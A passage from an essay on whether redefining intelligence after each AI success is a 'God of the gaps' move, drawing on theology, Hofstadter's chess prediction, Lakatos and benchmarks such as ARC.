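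Jordan Wales argues that a person must have consciousness and an inner life, which AI of the current kind could never acquire. Better performance couldn't settle whether he is right, because, as Dorobantu points out, every test anyone can think of measures outward behaviour. Dorobantu doubts that even a conscious machine would be a person, because its experience would be so unlike ours. Science can't yet explain consciousness, and if Wales had chosen it for that reason, his would be a God-of-the-gaps argument. But the idea that a person needs an inner life has reasons behind it that have nothing to do with the state of neuroscience.

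Others don't base the image of God on an ability. City Bible Forum's *ChatGPT and the rise of technology* says the doctrine endures as machines become more capable, and cites the theologian Herman Bavinck, who held that a human being is the image of God rather than having it. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* treats Christ as the measure of humanity and AI as a divine gift for human work. Su (2026), in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, reports that Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* repeats the Catholic Church's long-standing answer, that God created humans in his image and that they are embodied, relational and affective and have a conscience. Machines arguably lack all four traits, but this answer is far older than computers, so the Church can't have reached it by ruling out what computers can do.

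Better machines can't undermine these views, but only people who accept the doctrine have a reason to hold them. Dembski made much the same complaint about the idea of a God who is equally present in every natural process. Readers who don't believe in God will need something more like Arbesman's advice.

### How far the comparison holds

Arbesman and Sacasas both treat God of the gaps as a definition of "God" as whatever science can't explain. Hardly any believer has used the word that way. The people Drummond criticised believed in a creator for many reasons, but looked for him in the gaps in scientific knowledge. Their mistake resembles that of someone who values humanity for good reasons but defends it by listing what machines can't do. Defining intelligence as whatever AI can't yet do is more extreme, because someone who does so has no other account of intelligence.

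The two cases also differ in what people stand to lose. Believers who put God in a gap inferred his action from something they couldn't explain, so Paley's argument lost its evidence when Darwin explained the eye. We can watch people play chess, so we don't have to infer that they can, and Kasparov played no worse after Deep Blue beat him. People just stopped being the only good players. The comparison with theology therefore makes the human case look worse than it is, unless being the only good players was what mattered.

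The gaps charge also differs from the AI effect, which is a testable psychological claim about how people react when a machine succeeds. The gaps charge is a criticism of a concept and a prediction that anyone who relies on it will have to keep retreating. People might show the AI effect and be right each time, if they had learned something about the task. The criticism would also apply to a philosopher who defined intelligence as whatever AI cannot yet do but never reacted to a machine.

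The criticism, unlike the prediction, doesn't depend on engineers continuing to make progress. Drummond thought it would be wrong to confine God to the gaps even if science never filled them. Likewise, even if no machine ever learned to bring up a child, it would be absurd to say that the woman's intelligence had only ever amounted to bringing up a child.

The retreat of intelligence is also less orderly than the retreat of God that Bonhoeffer described, in which the frontier of knowledge moves steadily outward. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI is climbing a single scale towards human intelligence and beyond. They expect it to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. If so, the tasks left to humans at any date will be a mixture of hard and easy ones, not a set of higher abilities, and they may have nothing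 in common except that machines fail at them. This is another reason not to define intelligence as whatever is left.

The theologians were also concerned with a different kind of gap. Theirs were gaps in explanation, while defining intelligence as whatever AI cannot yet do depends on gaps in performance. With older programs, the two tended to close together, but engineers can now train a neural network to do a task without being able to explain how it does it. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote in 2023 that some of the models' behaviour appeared intelligent, and asked what kind of intelligence it was if not the human kind.

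This leaves room for a gaps argument in favour of machine intelligence. Someone might reason that a model must have understood the question because nobody can explain how it reached its answer. That is also an argument from ignorance, with a mind in the machine in place of God. The people who felt "blessed by the algorithm" were reasoning in a way close to this. Reed notes that even the creators of such algorithms often don't know how the algorithms reach their decisions, and he urges people to keep looking for an explanation, as Coulson told scientists to do.

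## When changing the definition of intelligence is justified

Dropping a test of intelligence is justified when the test turns out to be a poor one, though the "God of the gaps" charge treats this as a retreat. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been responding to small movements that people made when he reached the right number. Scientists were right to stop accepting hoof taps as proof of arithmetic, even though Hans had already passed the test. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, uses a horse that seemed to do mathematics as a warning about AI.

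Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes a neural network that learned to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones with high accuracy. Researchers reported in 2018 that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training photographs. A model may also do well because it has seen the questions before. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

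In each case, the reason to distrust the test is how the horse or the machine passed it. The critic who decided that checkers takes no thought, however, needed to know only that a machine was playing.

A test of intelligence is also different from a definition of it. Psychologists give people puzzles because those who solve them tend to be good at many other things. If a machine can solve the puzzles but do little else, the puzzles are a poor test for machines, though they may still be a good test for people.

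*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) considers whether people "rig the game" to go on feeling superior or revise their tests as they come to understand intelligence better. The paper doesn't choose between these explanations, but its history of testing supports the second for at least some revisions, because psychologists were changing their tests long before machines could take them. In the 1880s Francis Galton tried to measure intelligence by the sharpness of the senses. Wilhelm Wundt objected that complex thought, such as problem solving, mattered more, and his ideas influenced the first standard intelligence test. Later researchers noticed that such tests favoured people with a Western education and designed others that used no words.

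### Hofstadter's mistake about chess

Hofstadter, whom Arbesman accused of moving the goalposts, had published his view of chess seventeen years before he changed it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he predicted that any programs that could beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", or step back from a task and see it as a whole, and that a program that could do this would not stay confined to chess.

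In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov, who went on to win the match. Hofstadter called Deep Blue's win "a watershed event" but said it had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker. He said a machine could bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

In 1979, Hofstadter believed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue was close to being such a program, so he had to credit it with general intelligence or give up the belief. He had good evidence for giving it up. Davis notes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce an excellent next move. Anyone who insisted that Deep Blue must be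 intelligent because of Hofstadter's earlier claim would have been treating a failed prediction as a definition.

This was mostly a correction, and he admitted the mistake. His comparison with flight also avoids the absurd results of the remainder definition, since it doesn't imply that Kasparov is any less intelligent.

Another part of his response does look like a retreat. He now ranked chess below music and literature because it lacked their "deep emotional qualities", although his book had treated it as a creative pursuit comparable with composing. Deep Blue had shown only that a machine could play chess, which is no evidence that chess has less emotion in it than music. But he did not prepare a similar retreat for music or literature. He said that if a computer created either at an artistic level, he would feel that this was "a terrible thing".

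Davis defends Hofstadter more strongly than the facts allow. He accepts that the prediction was wrong but thinks the 1996 match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right", since Kasparov won by stepping outside the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak. He adds that the essential point would remain even if a later program withstood that strategy. Deep Blue beat Kasparov the next year, and Davis can't count Kasparov's victory as proof while treating his defeat as irrelevant. Davis would have done better to rely on the general claim that a reasoner who can abstract is more adaptable than one who can't, which is plausible regardless of who wins at chess.

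### False summits

The essay *Summits and Goalposts* offers a way to tell whether a change to a definition is a correction or an excuse. An ability may look sufficient for intelligence, or for friendship, until a machine has it, just as a climber may reach what looked like the top of a mountain and find that the path goes on. The essay's example comes from a graduate seminar on AI companions. If people can be friends entirely through text, it seems that a person and a chatbot could be too. A student who had such friendships with people replied that they had always involved an assumption that the friends would meet if one travelled near the other. The student had not realised this mattered until chatbots came along.

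The essay uses a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to separate such discoveries from rationalisations. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions and degenerating if they only accommodate evidence against it. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Ptolemaic astronomers, who believed that everything circled the Earth, kept adding small circles to the planets' paths, which explained known observations but predicted nothing new. A sceptic who drops one test of intelligence should therefore be able to say what passing the next would involve.

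A progressive revision can still be wrong. Urbain Le Verrier, one of those who predicted Neptune, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The proposal was respectable because observations could refute it. Astronomers looked for Vulcan and found that it wasn't there.

Togelius (2026), in *Complementary Intelligence*, thinks that each solved problem teaches people something about what they are not. He describes how AI researchers choose a task that people do well, get a computer to do it, and then find that the computer does it quite differently. Chess programs examine far more positions than people, who consider a few lines of play and judge the positions better. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers spent years encoding about 500 rules in MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood diseases. The builders of such systems found that experts struggled to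 state what they knew, and Togelius concludes that people don't store knowledge as a set of rules. DeepMind's early game-playing networks needed the equivalent of 38 days of play to learn an Atari game that a person can usually learn in under an hour.

These are findings about people, so they will stay true as machines improve. Human chess players consider only a few lines, however well a program plays. But Togelius also wants a picture of human intelligence that emphasises "the parts which our AI systems are not good at". This is the human of the gaps, and it can go out of date quickly. In April 2026 he wrote that few if any truly novel insights had come from language models, though he didn't know whether this was a fundamental limitation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved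 the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s.

Togelius prefers to think of intelligence as having both a size and a direction. He says that machines surpassed human intelligence many times, long ago, but also that they never will, because no machine's intelligence will have exactly the same direction as a human's. The second claim sets too strict a standard. No two people have exactly the same abilities either, so by that standard nobody could be more intelligent than anybody else.

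### Definitions that do not depend on what machines fail at

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also gave a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, and μ is an environment that gives it rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum runs over every environment a computer could produce.

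The formula doesn't refer to people or to what machines lack. If a machine learns to play chess, its score goes up and everyone else's stays the same. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objected to treating skill at tasks as intelligence. Programmers can give a machine skill by building in knowledge or by training it on huge amounts of data, so that skill may reflect the programmers more than the machine. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. On this view, a person who learns an Atari game in an hour is more intelligent than a network that needs 38 days, even if they reach the same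 score.

Pothos and Widdows disagree. They think it shouldn't matter how efficiently an agent reaches a result, or what knowledge it began with, because these depend on things like its body and built-in structure. They have a point that agents are hard to compare, since evolution prepared human brains over millions of years and nobody knows how to count that as experience. But ignoring efficiency altogether makes it hard to explain why a huge table of memorised answers isn't intelligent.

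Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, puts his definition into practice. The solver sees a few coloured grids, each paired with a changed version, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best models scored about 5% at first, while people solved nearly everything. OpenAI's o3 reached roughly 80% in late 2024, and a harder second version followed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on that version in the yearly contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

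The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players must discover the aim as well as the rules. Leading models scored below 1% at first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

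*Summits and Goalposts* treats the series as a model of honest revision, which seems right. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses the tests to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that standard. The standard stays the same as machines improve, so the gap can close, even though the phrase sounds like a remainder definition. The designers look for things that people can do and current AI can't, so a low score on a new version shows that they found a weakness, not how weak AI is in general. The comparison of actions doesn't settle the matter in the machine's favour either, because it ignores the training Astra received before it saw the games, and Chollet's definition would count that training.

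Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they reject a single scale and think every way of weighting the goals and environments is arbitrary. They call AI "strange" intelligence because its abilities are so uneven, and they don't accept one bizarre mistake as proof that a system lacks general intelligence. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from a high score on an IQ test.

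Mitchell gives evidence that one skill is a fair guide to similar skills in people, but often isn't in AI. For example, Apple researchers found in 2025 that every model they tested did worse on simple word problems containing an irrelevant detail, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Mitchell concludes that whatever picture of the world these systems have, it isn't like ours. They could still be intelligent. The weaker link between their skills helps explain why so many tests have disappointed people without anyone cheating. People chose chess or conversation as a sign of general ability because it is one in humans.

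### When a limit rests on knowledge

A sceptic may also have grounds for saying in advance that a machine can't do something. In theology, Robert Larmer argued in 2002 that reasoning from gaps is not always fallacious, because a believer may be relying on what scientists know about natural causes and not just on what scientists can't explain. If people who understand those causes well have searched hard for a natural explanation and failed, that failure is some evidence that none exists. The strength of this evidence depends on how well they understand the causes, and Larmer's critics would say that he overrates their understanding.

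We sometimes know very well how a machine works. IBM's engineers knew that Deep Blue would never discuss poetry because they knew what they had built. Language models are a harder case. Togelius points out that using a model doesn't change its internal settings, so it can't form lasting memories. He compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who has amnesia and writes himself notes. He bases this claimed limit on how the system works, and it is true of the models he describes.

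The inability to form lasting memories restricts AI models less than one might expect. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, its score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. The model still formed no lasting memories of its own, but the software around it performed much of that function. A component's limits are therefore weaker evidence about what engineers can build with it than about the component itself.

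### Four questions about a new standard

Anyone who proposes a new standard for intelligence after a machine has met the old one should be able to answer four questions.

- Did anyone state the standard before the machine succeeded?
- Is there a reason for it apart from the machine's success?
- Would its defenders apply it to people?
- What result would count against it?

A change of definition can still be justified if the answer to one of these questions is poor. Pfungst found the fault in the hoof-tapping test only after Hans had passed it, but he could explain the fault, and he would have said the same of a child who could add only while watching the teacher's face. But a standard doesn't test anything if nothing could count against it, and it then serves only to protect a conclusion.

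Pothos and Widdows propose that intelligence requires invention, inference, self-awareness and embodiment. They think chatbots lack a body and, apparently, self-awareness. They require a body because it gives an agent needs and a check on its beliefs, and they apply the standard evenly enough to conclude that many mammals are intelligent. But elsewhere in the paper they say that a good concept of intelligence would recognise agents without bodies. They also treat scientific achievement as a guide to whether chatbots are intelligent, so a system with no body that solves a famous problem ought to count against requiring a body. They could reply that proving somebody else's conjecture falls short of inventing quantum mechanics, their own example of what human minds can do.

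A version of that reply is now central to a current dispute. During 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A proof is verifiable because a computer can check every step, whereas research is open-ended because someone must choose a question and judge whether the answer was worth having. They report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall when she gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

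Kapoor and colleagues are asking whether AI can automate AI research, not defining intelligence, and they expect AI to keep improving quickly. Their distinction between work a computer can mark and work that needs expert judgement suits that question. One reason for it, independent of the proofs, is that developers can let a model practise on any number of problems if a computer marks the answers, whereas expert judgement is slow and expensive. Kapoor and colleagues have said what they will measure and plan to repeat the tests as models improve, so an agent whose papers satisfied the reviewers would count against them. But reviewers also reject many papers by people, so it would help to know how the same reviewers would rate human work of similar scope.

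The stronger claim that only open-ended work takes real intelligence is much harder to justify. The critics' best answer to it is that nobody before 2026 told mathematicians that their proofs took little intelligence because others could check them, and few would tell them so now. Being able to check a proof makes it easy to recognise but doesn't make it easy to find, and people long regarded finding one as among the hardest things a mind can do.

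Critics can also say that poor results on open-ended work may reflect the set-up rather than the model. OpenAI said this about ARC-AGI-3, and later scores largely supported it. The same may be true of research, but those scores can't establish that, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are verifiable: a computer can check whether the player has won, even though the games give no instructions.

The distinction could still turn into a remainder definition. If people call a task open-ended while AI fails at it and verifiable once AI succeeds, the chasm will never close, whatever machines do. Researchers can prevent this by classifying tasks as open-ended or verifiable before they test the next model.
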